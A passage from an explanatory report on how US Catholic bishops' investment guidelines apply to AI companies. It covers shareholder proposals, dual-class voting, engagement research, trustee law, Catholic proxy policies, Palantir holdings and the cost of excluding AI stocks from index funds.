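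The Microsoft example is weak evidence of investor influence. In July 2023, when the White House was collecting voluntary commitments from AI companies, Microsoft had already promised to publish such a report every year. The coalition may have improved the contents, but it can't take credit for the report itself. Samsung's new team is better evidence, although it is still looking at an assessment and has not yet protected anyone's rights.

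CBIS reports more results from its work on child safety. It says that Verizon now scans images and videos in its cloud storage for child sexual abuse material, and that Apple introduced new protections for young children in 2021 and extended default protections to teenagers in late 2025. CBIS had filed a shareholder proposal at Apple and still leads a group of investors in talks with the company.

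Its account leaves out a system that Apple also announced in August 2021 to detect known abuse images among photos that customers uploaded to its cloud service. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could demand the same tool to search for political material, and Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022. CBIS says AI systems should resist "any type of surveillance", but it also complains that "privacy-first design choices" make it harder to find abuse. An investor who asks a company for both privacy and detection should say which matters more when they conflict, or the company can satisfy one request by refusing the other.

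CBIS and its partners now plan to base their requests on foreseeable harm. Plaintiffs in child safety lawsuits increasingly argue that the products themselves are defective, in addition to asking what companies do to remove bad content. Focusing on foreseeable harm could help investors win votes, because shareholders with no interest in moral theology may still want to know whether the company designed a product that will cost it billions in court.

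Some of the work concerns companies that use AI but don't develop it. In late 2025 CBIS filed a proposal at the country's largest home improvement retailer, which CBIS does not name but which is Home Depot. The proposal concerned licence-plate data from cameras in the retailer's car parks, particularly the sharing of that data with the police and others. Software that reads licence plates can record where millions of people shop. These records can protect staff by helping to catch gangs of thieves, but they could also help immigration officers find a worker buying paint. It is unclear whether the proposal reached a vote.

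CBIS gives no dates or vote figures for its proposals at Apple, Meta and Alphabet, so its influence is hard to compare with that of other investors. On AI in general, it describes meetings in 2025 and 2026 but no votes at the large developers. The 2024 votes below, on other investors' proposals, give a better idea of how much support such requests can attract.

| Company and date | Main filer | Request | In favour |
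|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, February | AFL-CIO | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | About 37.5% |
| Meta, May | Arjuna Capital, an investment firm | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June | Arjuna Capital | The same | About 18% |
| Microsoft, December | National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group | Report on how it obtains data to train AI | About 36% |

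All four proposals failed. The support for those from a union federation at Apple and a conservative group at Microsoft suggests that many investors will back a request for information about AI regardless of who makes it. They do not always do so. In February 2025, Apple's shareholders rejected a proposal on AI data from the same conservative group.

Apple published principles for responsible AI in June 2024, four months after the AFL-CIO's proposal won more than a third of the vote. But Apple was announcing its own AI features at the time, and would probably have published some principles even without the proposal. Most claims about the effects of engagement have this problem, because investors know what they asked for and what the company later did, but rarely what it would have done without being asked.

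### Why proposals fail

Meta and Alphabet have dual-class shares, so some shares carry more votes than others, and the founders hold most of the high-vote shares. The much lower votes at these companies therefore do not mean that their ordinary shareholders care less about AI.

In a simple example, a company has 1 billion shares. Its founder owns 150 million, each with ten votes, and outside investors own the other 850 million, each with one. The founder therefore has 15 percent of the shares but 64 percent of the votes (1.5 billion of 2.35 billion). An order of nuns proposes a report on how the company's chatbot affects children, and all the shareholders vote on the proposal.

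| | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investors | 510 million | 340 million |
| Founder | 0 | 1,500 million |
| Total | 510 million (21.7%) | 1,840 million (78.3%) |

Sixty percent of the outside investors supported the nuns, but they still lost by more than three to one. If every share had carried one vote, the nuns would have won with 51 percent. The founder could have defeated them even if every outside investor had voted in favour.

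The resubmission rules then make the defeat worse. To reach 25 percent of all votes, the nuns need the support of 69 percent of outside investors. If they receive 21.7 percent at a third vote, the company can exclude the subject for three years after that vote, even though most outside investors wanted the report. Something similar happened at Meta, where Arjuna Capital's proposal received 17 percent of the vote, roughly half of the votes that the founder, Mark Zuckerberg, did not control.

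Anthropic's plans leave even less room for outside investors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, published by Fortune in October 2026, describes the voting arrangement in the company's filing to go public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the vote, so the founders could defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported.

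The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, but the trust's power has no end date. One argument for the trust is that most shareholders want profit, and trustees with no shares may find it easier to put safety first. A bishop could approve of that aim. But a church investor who justifies owning AI companies by its ability to influence them has a weaker justification at Anthropic. It could try to persuade the managers or the trustees by writing to them, as anyone can.

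Proposals also fail at companies without a controlling founder, often because the largest fund managers oppose them. Of the two largest, Vanguard supported none of the 400 environmental and social proposals it considered at American companies in the 2024 proxy season, and BlackRock supported about 4 percent worldwide, down from nearly half in 2021. The managers said that many recent proposals were too prescriptive or asked for things companies already did. Republican politicians had also attacked the managers for using other people's money to impose political views, and some states had withdrawn funds.

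In February 2025 the SEC issued guidance that gave the biggest asset managers another reason for caution. Under the guidance, an investor with more than 5 percent of a company may have to disclose much more if it pressures the company's management, for example by threatening to vote against directors unless the company adopts a policy. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly paused their meetings with companies while they worked out what they could safely say.

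The caution has spread beyond the United States. Amy Browne is head of stewardship at CCLA, which manages money for British churches and charities. In Investment Week's *CCLA's Amy Browne on getting creative with stewardship amid the backlash* (2026), she described investors' efforts to influence companies as "less vocal, more cautious and less ambitious overall".

Catholic investors do not always vote for each other's proposals. Many leave the voting to a fund manager or to a standard policy that usually supports the board. This may partly change because in 2026 the two main proxy advisers began offering a voting policy written at The Catholic University of America.

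A shareholder proposal can change a company even if it loses the vote. Support of 30 percent is embarrassing at a widely held company, and Glass Lewis, a proxy adviser, expects boards to talk to shareholders and respond when a proposal gets that much. Managers also know that unhappy investors may vote against directors the next year. In 1971 the Episcopal Church asked General Motors to leave South Africa, in one of the first shareholder proposals from a religious body to an American company. It received little more than 1 percent of the vote. General Motors stayed until 1986, when it also faced sanctions and a weak South African economy, so the vote did not force it out. But the proposal helped to start the organised shareholder campaigning that Catholic orders soon joined.

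### Voting compared with selling

*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares the two methods mathematically. "Exit" means selling a company's shares or boycotting its products, and "voice" means voting to change what the company does. The economists conclude that voice leads to the best result for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, while exit does so only if everybody is significantly responsible.

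Their argument starts with a company that can prevent some harm at a cost to its shareholders. An investor who votes as if the decision depended on her will support the change, in a simplified form of the model, if:

s × k < λ × (h − k)

- s is the fraction of the company she owns.
- k is what the change costs the company.
- h is the value of the harm it prevents.
- λ is the weight she gives to a dollar of benefit to other people, compared with a dollar of her own.

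Suppose a church fund owns $1 million of the shares in an AI company worth $100 billion, or 0.001 percent. A safeguard would reduce the company's value by $5 billion and prevent $8 billion of harm to people outside it. The safeguard would cost the fund $50,000. Everyone else would gain about $3 billion in total, after subtracting the other shareholders' losses. The fund should vote for the safeguard if it is willing to give up $1 so that others gain $60,000. Almost anyone with a conscience would agree to that, and if most shareholders do, the company will adopt the safeguard.

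Selling shares can influence a company by lowering its share price. To persuade managers who care only about that price, the investors who sell must push it down by more than the 5 percent that the safeguard would cost. Berk and van Binsbergen's work suggests that the fall would be tiny unless a very large part of the market took part. Each investor who sells also accepts a less balanced portfolio in return for making a small contribution to a campaign that may fail, and gives up their votes to people who care less about the issue.

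The result reverses if most investors are purely selfish. They will vote down the safeguard even if it would cost them far less than other people would gain. The responsible minority can then do more by selling its shares than by voting, though selling will usually achieve less than the best outcome. A bishop choosing between voting and selling would therefore need to know whether most other shareholders are purely selfish.

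The model also assumes that investors hold small stakes in many companies, that they know the costs and harms, and that companies do what the majority decides. Leading AI companies meet these conditions poorly. Most votes on AI are advisory, fund managers cast many of them, and a few people hold most of the votes at Meta and Alphabet. At a company that one person controls, the outcome depends only on whether that person is slightly socially responsible.

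Neither selling shares nor pressing for change as a shareholder gives investors much leverage over a founder with majority control, who can ignore both shareholder pressure and a small fall in the share price. Investors may achieve more by supporting a law, which would bind the founder too. They could also ask for equal voting rights, but proposals for this have repeatedly failed at Meta and Alphabet, where the founders control most of the votes.

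Catholic investors may also disagree with how the model measures success. If the safeguard cost $5 billion but prevented only $4 billion of harm, the model's responsible investors would reject it. A Catholic investor might still support it if the harm fell on children and the company was choosing to inflict it. The church holds that some wrongs are unacceptable however large the profit. For the same reason, winning shareholder votes is not enough for an investor who believes that a company's whole business is wrong.

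### How often engagement succeeds

*Active Ownership* (2015), by Elroy Dimson, Oğuzhan Karakaş and Xi Li, uses the records of a large institutional investor that privately approached 613 American companies about environmental, social and governance problems between 1999 and 2009. The investor achieved its aim in 18 percent of the 2,152 efforts recorded, after about a year and a half on average.

An 18 percent success rate is respectable for a method that consists mostly of letters and meetings. In the year after a successful engagement began, the company's shares returned about 7 percentage points more than expected, while failed engagements had no clear effect on returns. A church investor can cite this finding to reassure other shareholders that its requests need not cost them money.

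The study has weaknesses as evidence of influence. The investor recorded its own successes and chose which companies to approach, and it may have chosen ones that were already about to improve. It also managed far more money than most Catholic institutions do. Its requests were often modest. A company can adopt a policy or publish a report without giving up much, but a chatbot company that makes its product less absorbing risks losing revenue, so requests of that kind probably succeed less often.

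Davidson Heath and colleagues reached a gloomier conclusion in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (2023), a study of American funds that market themselves as socially responsible. These funds owned shares in companies that polluted less and treated workers better. But when the funds received more money for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct, the companies did not noticeably improve. The funds also made little use of shareholder proposals.

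The two studies are compatible. Dimson and colleagues examined an investor that made thousands of specific requests, while many of the funds that Heath and colleagues examined seem to have chosen good companies without asking them to change. A diocese should therefore ask its fund manager which companies it approached last year, what it asked for and what it did when they refused. A manager that claims to practise engagement but cannot answer these questions is probably not doing so.

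In *Does Corporate Social Responsibility Lead to Superior Financial Performance?* (2015), Caroline Flammer compared social and environmental shareholder proposals that narrowly passed with others that narrowly failed. A company where 50.5 percent voted yes is probably much like one where 49.5 percent did, so any later difference between them probably comes from the vote. On the day of the meeting, share prices rose by nearly 2 percent more when a proposal passed. This suggests that investors expected the changes to pay for themselves, but the evidence covers only proposals that about half of shareholders supported. Few proposals on AI have come near that level.

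None of these studies covers AI companies since the boom began. They suggest that an investor should make specific requests, pursue them for a couple of years and expect to fail more often than not. CBIS's seven-year engagement with the prison operators fits that pattern, except that CBIS eventually left. An investor engaging with an AI developer also needs to set a point at which it will accept that the engagement has failed, because otherwise the developer can offer another meeting every year without changing anything.

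### Investing for social benefit

Social impact investing fits the third strategy in the 2021 guidelines, which is to promote the common good. Sadowski reported at the time that the additions to the text included guidance on it. An impact investment aims for a particular social benefit as well as a financial return. Common examples are loans for affordable housing, deposits in credit unions that serve poor neighbourhoods, and funds that lend to very small businesses.

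CBIS calls this approach "enhancement", which it defines as directing capital toward solutions to social and environmental problems. A loan to a housing association goes to the association, whereas money spent on second-hand shares goes to the seller. The investor still has to ask whether the borrower would have found the money anyway. If a bank was about to make the same loan on the same terms, the diocese's loan houses no additional people.

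Suppose a diocese lends $500,000 at 2 percent interest to a rural clinic that wants to buy equipment that uses AI to detect eye disease in people with diabetes. These patients otherwise have to travel two hours to a specialist. A bank would have charged 8 percent, so the clinic saves $30,000 a year. The diocese gives up $15,000 a year in interest, because it could have earned 5 percent on safe bonds. It also takes on the risk that the clinic will fail, which is why the bank's rate is higher. If that risk costs a lender an average of 3 percent a year, or another $15,000, the diocese's full cost is also $30,000 a year.

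The diocese has then in effect given the clinic $30,000 a year. That may be an excellent gift, but the trustees should recognise that it is one. The loan is better than a gift if the diocese knows the clinic well enough to see that the bank has overestimated the risk, or if no bank would have lent at all. It also gives the clinic a large sum at once, most of which the diocese expects to get back and lend again.

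Investors in venture capital funds, which back young, riskier companies, make similar sacrifices. In *Impact Investing* (2021), Brad Barber, Adair Morse and Ayako Yasuda studied which funds investors chose and estimated that investors accepted expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower a year from those with a social aim. On $1 million, that is $25,000 to $37,000 in the first year. A bishops' conference that needs its reserve to pay staff can afford lower returns on a small part of its money, but probably not on all of it.

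It is unclear whether the 2026 guidelines give impact investing any role in AI. InfoVaticana's account of the revision mentions only two strategies, avoiding harm and working for change. It also mentions only those two for the 2021 guidelines, which had three, so the omission does not show that the bishops dropped the third.

If the bishops did apply it to AI, buying shares in a leading developer would be a poor way to follow it. These companies can raise billions from investors who want only a profit, so a diocese's money would make no difference to what they build. The clinic's eye equipment is a better candidate. Speech software for a language with few wealthy speakers and a tool that helps tenants understand an eviction notice are too, because commercial investors may have little interest in paying for either.

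## How voluntary guidelines reach Catholic portfolios

The bishops' vote settled how the conference invests its own money, but most Catholic money in the United States belongs to nearly 200 dioceses, several hundred religious orders, and hospitals, universities and charities with their own boards. Christian reports that the conference shares the guidelines with such bodies "for their voluntary use". InfoVaticana calls the guidelines a moral reference for dioceses.

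### Who has to follow the guidelines

Canon law, the Catholic Church's internal legal system, gives the conference a few powers to bind dioceses, but none over their investments. Some of these powers are financial, such as setting the value above which a bishop needs the Vatican's permission to sell church property. Even on a permitted subject, a rule needs the support of two-thirds of the conference's voting members and the Vatican's approval. The conference could ask the Vatican for a similar power over investments, but the bishops would then be asking for limits on their own freedom.

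Every diocese must have a finance council of at least three people who know about finance and civil law, and the bishop must consult it on his more important financial decisions. The council's members may have more influence over whether the diocese adopts the guidelines than any committee of the national bishops' conference. Religious orders own their property separately, so a bishop cannot tell the Jesuits or the Franciscans in his diocese which shares to buy.

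At the same assembly, the bishops approved a resolution on diocesan financial reporting, through which they supervise each other without a central authority. They first passed it in 2000 and have renewed it for five years at a time, according to Catholic Culture. The bishops of a province report on their finance councils to the archbishop, who must in turn report to the province's senior bishop. The bishops could use the same arrangement to ask whether each diocese has a written investment policy, while leaving each free to choose its own shares.

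Voluntary guidelines become binding when an institution writes them into a contract. If a diocese's contract requires its investment manager to follow the USCCB guidelines, the manager breaches it by buying shares in a company the guidelines exclude. If the contract refers to the guidelines "as amended", the AI section applies as soon as the bishops approve it, but if the contract names the 2021 version, the section doesn't apply until the diocese rewrites the contract.

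An institution may have several sets of guidelines to choose from. Catholic Charities USA's *AI Ethics Guide for Catholic Charities 2026* (2026) refers local agencies to their own investment guidelines, their diocese's, the bishops' and those of the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences. These may conflict, since an agency could have a strict policy on surveillance software while its diocese has no policy on AI.

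Jean-Baptiste de Franssu, then head of the Vatican bank, said in a 2024 interview published by the USCCB that many bishops, and especially many members of religious orders, had little idea how to align their investments with their faith. He helped design a 20-hour online course to train them. A superior with little investment experience will probably rely on a fund manager to decide what counts as "Catholic".

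### The legal duties of trustees

Catholic trustees must also obey state law on managing charitable funds. Every state except Pennsylvania has adopted a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a 2006 model law that covers most charities' investment funds. Under it, trustees must act in good faith and with the care an ordinarily prudent person would use in their position. They must diversify the fund's investments unless special circumstances justify not doing so, keep costs reasonable, and choose and supervise outside managers carefully. A donor's written instructions take priority over the trustees' preferences.

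The same law requires trustees to consider the charity's purposes and any special value an asset has for those purposes, which gives a Catholic institution room for moral exclusions. A diocese exists to teach and practise Catholicism, so its trustees can easily defend refusing shares in an abortion provider. Trustees who excluded a third of the stock market over AI would need a much fuller record, including the exclusion's likely cost and how the fund would stay diversified.

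Pension money differs from other Catholic investments because it supports retired workers, who may not share the employer's moral views. Under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the main federal pension law, managers must act solely in the interest of the plan's members. ERISA exempts "church plans", and in 2017 the Supreme Court held that plans run by church-affiliated hospitals could qualify. Trustees of an exempt plan have more freedom to follow the bishops, but the members lose the protection of ERISA's funding rules and federal pension insurance.

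That loss can be serious. About 1,100 former employees of St. Clare's, a closed Catholic hospital in Schenectady, New York, lost some or all of their pensions after the hospital's exempt plan ran short of money. The shortfall came from underfunding, not moral exclusions, but trustees of a poorly funded plan still have a strong reason to avoid unnecessary risks, even for a good cause.

A Catholic institution can also decide not to follow the guidelines, or interpret them loosely. In a September 2025 report, the union National Nurses United accused Ascension, one of the largest Catholic health systems, of investing hundreds of millions of dollars of its pension fund in industries at odds with Catholic teaching, including weapons, mining and fossil fuels (Religion News Service, *Nurses' union report criticizes Ascension health system for investments against Catholic values*, 2025). The union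 was negotiating a contract with Ascension, so it had a reason to embarrass the company. Its list was also broader than the bishops' exclusions. In 2021 the bishops had excluded only certain kinds of weapons and had chosen to engage with companies on the environment, so investing in an oil company did not necessarily conflict with their guidelines.

### From a sentence to a list of companies

Suppose a diocese decides not to own companies that offer companion chatbots to children. It is unclear whether the bishops have any such rule in mind. The finance council would have to define the terms before anyone could apply the rule. For example, if a company bans users under 18 but never checks their ages, the council would have to decide whether that company still offers chatbots to children.

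The diocese's fund manager then turns the policy into instructions for staff. After the bishops approved the 2021 guidelines, CBIS published a table that sorted them into investment restrictions and active ownership. Staff who buy and sell shares apply the restrictions, and those who write to companies and vote the shares handle active ownership. A manager who reads the AI section as advice about engagement will put it under active ownership, and the fund's list of companies may not change.

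Most managers buy data from specialised vendors rather than research thousands of companies themselves. The vendors classify companies by industry, by product and by how much they earn from each activity. They develop categories in response to demand, so data on tobacco companies, which investors have been avoiding for decades, is easy to buy. To create a category for companion chatbots, analysts have to start by reading app store listings, terms of service and company reports.

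Even careful analysts can produce an inaccurate list when few companies offer the product. Suppose a vendor covers 3,000 companies, and 30 of them offer companion chatbots to children. The analysts find 24 of the 30 and wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 2,970, or about 30 companies. More than half of the 54 names on the list are then wrong, although the analysts classified 99 percent of companies correctly. The manager can fix most of this by checking the 54 names, which takes far less work than checking 3,000. Finding the six companies that the vendor missed is harder, and parents, teachers and other investors may notice them first.

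If the diocese has its own account, it can use the list to tell the manager what to sell, but in a pooled fund the manager applies the same list to every client. Small institutions usually can't afford separate accounts, so their choice of fund matters more than the details of their own policy.

The shares a diocese keeps after applying its exclusion list carry voting rights. The diocese can write its own voting instructions, adopt a proxy adviser's Catholic policy or leave the decision to the manager. The resulting votes can conflict with the exclusion list. For example, a diocese that refuses to own companion-chatbot companies might still hold a phone maker whose app store sells their products, and a standard voting policy might call for voting with the phone maker's board against a proposal on children's safety.

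### Catholic voting policies

Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) revised its Catholic voting policy in February 2022, three months after the bishops approved the 2021 guidelines. Kim and Svogun (2024), in *Conformity of Institutional Shareholder Services' (ISS) Catholic-Faith Based Proxy Voting Guidelines*, checked how well the 2023 edition of the policy matched the bishops' text. Both teach at the business school of The Catholic University of America. Where they thought the 98-page policy fell short, they set its wording beside a passage from the guidelines or another church document and drafted a replacement.

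| Subject | ISS policy in 2023 | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | One general instruction under "Miscellaneous" | Put it at the front, and add euthanasia, in vitro fertilisation, cloning and research on fetal cells |
| Medical treatment to change a person's sex | No instruction | Support proposals to review or end a company's involvement |
| Sexual orientation and gender identity | Support protection from discrimination at work | Remove the section |
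| Pornography | Support reviews of a company's involvement | Also support proposals to reduce it |
| Weapons | Instructions that the authors found too weak | Also support converting military factories to other uses |
| Poor communities | A discussion of charitable giving | Also support community groups and low-income housing |

They also complained that about 62 of the 98 pages dealt with corporate governance and pay, mostly matters that the bishops never mention. This is weak evidence of bad priorities, because shareholders mostly vote on routine matters such as electing directors, approving pay and appointing auditors, and ISS's clients need instructions for all of them. ISS noted that proposals about abortion were rare.

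A stronger criticism is that the voting policy omits euthanasia and human cloning. The bishops said in 2021 that they would not invest in companies directly involved in either, so a Catholic client could reasonably expect the policy to cover both.

The proposal to delete the section on sexual orientation is more debatable. The 2021 passage that Kim and Svogun quote is about surgery and drugs, not whether a company may dismiss someone for being gay. They also cite church teaching that people should accept their sexual identity. But the Catechism rejects "unjust discrimination" against gay people, and the bishops wanted companies to act against discrimination. Catholics disagree about which legal protections follow from this, so the deletion would reflect one interpretation of church teaching rather than correct a mistake.

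ISS had also interpreted the guidelines, basing its policy partly on positions developed by members of ICCR, the coalition of religious investors. Kim and Svogun wanted to remove the reference to ICCR. The Knights of Columbus, a Catholic men's organisation with its own investment firm, helped to pay for the study, and Grabowski, who advises that firm, commented on it. Readers can check the comparison against the published texts, but Kim and Svogun decided what counted as a gap based on their own view of what matters most.

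The study also compared documents without counting votes. A researcher could measure how much the gaps matter by filling in a year of real ballots under both versions. If only 20 of a client's 5,000 votes came out differently, the choice of policy would matter less than the study suggests, although those 20 might be the ones bishops care about most.

None of the study's eight recommendations concerned AI, because the 2021 guidelines had no section on it. The closest recommendation asked media companies to support marriage and the family. ISS now has to decide what the AI section in the 2026 guidelines means for votes on AI. If it works as fast as it did in 2022, its Catholic policy will change around February 2027, before most American companies hold their annual meetings in the spring.

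Egan-Jones, a smaller proxy adviser, also has a Catholic policy, which EJProxy's *Faith-Based* describes as "governed by" the bishops' guidelines. Egan-Jones published an overview of its 2026 policy in December 2025 and a list of changes in January 2026, so neither could reflect the bishops' new guidelines. But under the policy, Egan-Jones generally supports proposals that promote corporate social responsibility, and it considers job security and wages. It would probably support a request for a report on how AI affects a company's workers, even without a rule on AI.

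The fund manager CBIS set out its position on AI after the encyclical and before the bishops voted. It favoured engagement and wanted investors to ask companies how their AI affects workers, for example when it screens job applicants, assigns tasks, tracks performance or replaces people. If the guidelines' AI section also relies mostly on engagement, CBIS will have little to change.

A manager who dislikes the bishops' approach can also choose another Catholic standard. The Catholic magazine Omnes reported that Bloomberg's index business agreed at a 2024 conference in London to work with Catholic institutions on an index based on *Mensuram Bonam*, using criteria that go beyond those of the US bishops. National Catholic Register's *What Makes a 'Catholic' Investment?* describes two new Vatican-linked indexes of 50 companies each. Competition may improve the standards, but it also lets a fund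 choose the one that excludes the fewest popular shares.

### Palantir and the Catholic funds

Six days after the vote, Pan and Iain Overton reported in a National Catholic Reporter opinion article that at least six Catholic-branded funds hold Palantir. Anyone can check such a claim, because exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares, generally publish their holdings every day, and mutual funds must disclose theirs at least every quarter.

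The MoA Catholic Values Index Fund, for example, owned 314 Palantir shares worth $26,500 on 31 March 2025, according to *MoA Catholic Values Index Fund PLTR Holdings History*, a page on GuruFocus, a website that tracks investors' holdings. The shares made up 0.37 percent of the fund's portfolio, roughly what an ordinary S&P 500 fund would have held. The fund first bought them in the last quarter of 2024, just after Palantir joined the S&P 500. This suggests that the manager was following an index rather than picking Palantir for its prospects.

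The headline on Pan and Overton's article refers to "millions" in "military AI firms", so the total may include other companies. A fund with 0.37 percent of its money in Palantir would need about $270 million in assets to own $1 million of the shares. Catholic investors who object to Palantir therefore have the most reason to examine the larger funds.

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines large amounts of battlefield data to help armies choose targets faster. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, expected people to remember the war in Iran as the "first large-scale combat operation" that AI really drove. Maven is part of how an army fights, but the bishops' 2021 rule on weapons did not clearly cover such software.

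CBIS's own exclusions have a similar gap. It refuses to own makers of nuclear weapons, assault weapons, certain large weapons, or small arms for civilians and their key components. Nothing on this list plainly covers targeting software, though an analyst could argue that it is as necessary to a modern missile as the engine. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct, concludes in a briefing on pension funds that even responsible investors probably own companies involved in the "weaponisation of AI".

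*Magnifica humanitas* offers a better test than a list of weapons. In the USCCB's summary, Leo sets three conditions for using AI in war:

- a human being must be accountable, with a clear chain of responsibility
- lethal force must stay under responsible human control
- countries must work together to restrain the arms race and protect civilians

Good software could help meet the condition on accountability by recording who approved each strike and what that person knew. Human control is harder to judge. The USCCB describes an autonomous weapon as one that finds and attacks targets without human intervention, so a system that proposes targets for officers to approve is not one. But if Maven proposed 400 targets a day, divided among four officers who each worked ten hours, they would have six minutes for each target. If it proposed 2,400, they would have one minute, and their approval might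 mean very little. The army decides how many officers to assign, but Palantir can design the software to slow down their reviews or speed them up.

International cooperation depends on governments, but an investor can ask Palantir whether it lobbies against limits on military AI. It is unclear whether the bishops' AI section mentions weapons.

Palantir's defenders argue that its products save lives. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), published on the day of the bishops' vote, describes the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians. Better data could plausibly stop an army from bombing a school it had mistaken for a barracks. Investors would still need evidence from real wars, such as how often the software misidentified targets and how many civilians those errors killed. An army that can strike accurately may also strike more often, so total deaths could rise even if each attack became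 safer.

Another argument is that precise AI targeting deters attacks by increasing the losses an aggressor can expect (24/7 Wall St., *Palantir CEO*, 2026). A bishop could accept this argument for a country facing invasion. It is less help in judging how an army uses Maven in a war that has already begun, because that depends on whether the war is just and whether the army spares civilians.

A revenue threshold is hard to apply to Palantir. According to 24/7 Wall St., the company's revenue from the US government was $570 million in the last quarter of 2025, about 40 percent of its total revenue. That is far above the usual limits of 5 or 10 percent, but the government also buys Palantir's software for health care, immigration enforcement and ordinary administration. An investor would need to know how much of the revenue came from military targeting, and much of that work is secret.

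Palantir's immigration work exposes a gap in another rule. According to Global Sisters Report, the company won a contract in 2025 to develop surveillance systems for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports migrants. The bishops now refuse to own companies that build or administer private detention centres. Read literally, that rule would exclude a company that builds a detention centre but not one whose software is used to find the people held there. Software can have many legitimate uses, which is a reason to treat the two differently, but a system designed for ICE is no more general-purpose than a detention centre.

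Catholic sisters used a shareholder proposal at Palantir's 2026 annual meeting to ask the company to assess how its work affects human rights and publish the assessment. The Missionary Oblates of Mary Immaculate, a Catholic order of priests and brothers, joined Protestant investors in filing a related proposal. These investors had to own Palantir shares to file, so owning shares doesn't prove that a Catholic investor approves of the company. Both proposals were unlikely to pass. Palantir's three founders can cast just under half of all the votes, so a proposal they oppose needs nearly all the remaining votes.

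An index fund manager has a reasonable defence for holding Palantir too. Clients asked for a fund that follows an index and applies the bishops' rules, and the 2021 rules did not exclude the company. A manager who added private moral judgments might drop companies that some clients wanted to own. But this defence does not cover voting against the sisters, because following an index does not require it.

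New Polity's *The Case Against Blind Investing* is harsher and argues that Catholic funds are "not much better" than the ordinary retirement funds they replace. Catholics who agree can choose a stricter fund or ask their current one to exclude Palantir. If Palantir is still a small part of the fund, excluding it will hardly affect returns.

### An index fund without the largest AI companies

The Global X S&P 500 Catholic Values ETF is an exchange-traded fund that applies Catholic exclusions to the S&P 500. MarketXLS's *Global X S&P 500 Catholic Values ETF* lists the fund's ten largest holdings as of late 2025, six of which are companies that develop advanced AI, rent out the computers it runs on or design the chips.

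| Company | Share of the fund |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 8.24% |
| Microsoft | 7.53% |
| Amazon | 4.15% |
| Alphabet (two classes of shares) | 3.77% |
| Meta | 3.13% |
| Broadcom | 2.62% |
| Total | 29.44% |

Adding Apple, at 5.89 percent, would bring the total to 35.33 percent. Share prices have since moved, and weights in the ordinary S&P 500 differ somewhat, but these figures are close enough to show the size of the problem.

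If a fund drops the six companies and spreads the money across everything else in proportion, the effect on its return in any year is:

D = w × (R − A)

- D is the return of the fund without the six companies, minus the return of the full fund.
- w is the share of the full fund that the six companies made up.
- R is the return on all the other companies.
- A is the return on the six AI companies.

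The next table applies this to a fund of $10 million in three imaginary years.

| AI companies | Other companies | Full fund | Without the six | Effect on $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +30% | +8% | +14.5% | +8% | $648,000 less |
| +10% | +10% | +10% | +10% | None |
| −40% | −5% | −15.3% | −5% | $1.03 million more |

Professional investors measure this kind of risk by tracking error, the standard deviation of the yearly difference between a fund and its index. Suppose returns on the AI companies vary by 25 percent a year and returns on the others by 15 percent, with a correlation of 0.7. The difference between the two groups then varies by about 18 percent:

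√(25² + 15² − 2 × 0.7 × 25 × 15) ≈ 18

Multiplying by 29.44 percent gives a tracking error of about 5.3 percentage points. If the differences follow a normal distribution and average zero, the fund will finish within 5.3 points of the index in about two years out of three. In about one year in twenty, it will finish more than 10 points ahead or behind. Leaving out a company with a weight of 0.37 percent gives a tracking error of only about 0.2 points, even if its shares are four times as volatile as the other companies'.

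Good and bad years partly cancel out, but over ten years the average yearly gap would still typically be about 1.7 points in either direction. If the full fund earned 8 percent a year, $10 million would grow to about $21.6 million. A fund 1.7 points a year behind would reach about $18.4 million, and one 1.7 points a year ahead would reach about $25.2 million.

Fund designers usually reduce tracking error by replacing an excluded company with similar ones. The index behind the Global X fund keeps each sector at about the same weight as in the S&P 500, so when it drops a drug maker, other health-care companies take its place. This method doesn't work well for excluding AI companies. Suppose technology companies make up 34 percent of the fund. Nvidia, Microsoft and Broadcom account for 18.39 percentage points of that, so without them the remaining technology companies would have to more than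 double in weight. Apple, which also sells AI, would rise from about 6 percent of the fund to nearly 13 percent.

A fund could instead hold half the usual amount of each AI company. This would halve the tracking error, to about 2.7 points, and the fund would keep half its votes. Holding half would be an odd response to a company whose whole business is wrong. It makes more sense for an investor who thinks the companies do both good and harm, or who wants to keep some influence as a shareholder while depending less on their profits.

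The legal duty to diversify does not clearly favour the full index. The fund's ten largest positions made up 38.7 percent of its value, and most were in companies whose fortunes depend on AI. Trustees who worried about a crash could prudently hold less in those companies for financial reasons alone. But they would still have to explain the decision to donors and pensioners if AI shares rose for another five years. An endowment that spends 4 percent a year can wait out poor returns more easily than a conference that suddenly needs $15 million to cover a gap in its income.
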